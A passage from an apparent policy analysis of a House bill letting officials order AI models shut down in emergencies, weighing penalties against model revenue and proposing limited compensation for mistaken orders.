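Penalties could change this calculation, but those in the House bill may be too small. A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, but a model that brought in more than $7.3 billion a year would earn more than that each day. The government could also go to court to force a shutdown, so the company might not be able to keep the model running for long just by paying the penalty.

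Officials may have the opposite incentive. They may lose their jobs if they fail to stop a model that then causes a disaster, but if they stop a harmless one, most of the losses fall on the company and its customers. The House bill offers no compensation for a mistaken order, so it does little to make officials weigh those losses.

If companies received compensation for every mistaken stop, an official worried about a $500 million bill might hesitate while a real attack spread, and companies would have less reason to prepare for an interruption. A narrower rule could require compensation only when officials had no reasonable basis for the order or kept it in force after the evidence no longer supported it. Officials could still act quickly on uncertain evidence, but they would have a reason to keep checking it.
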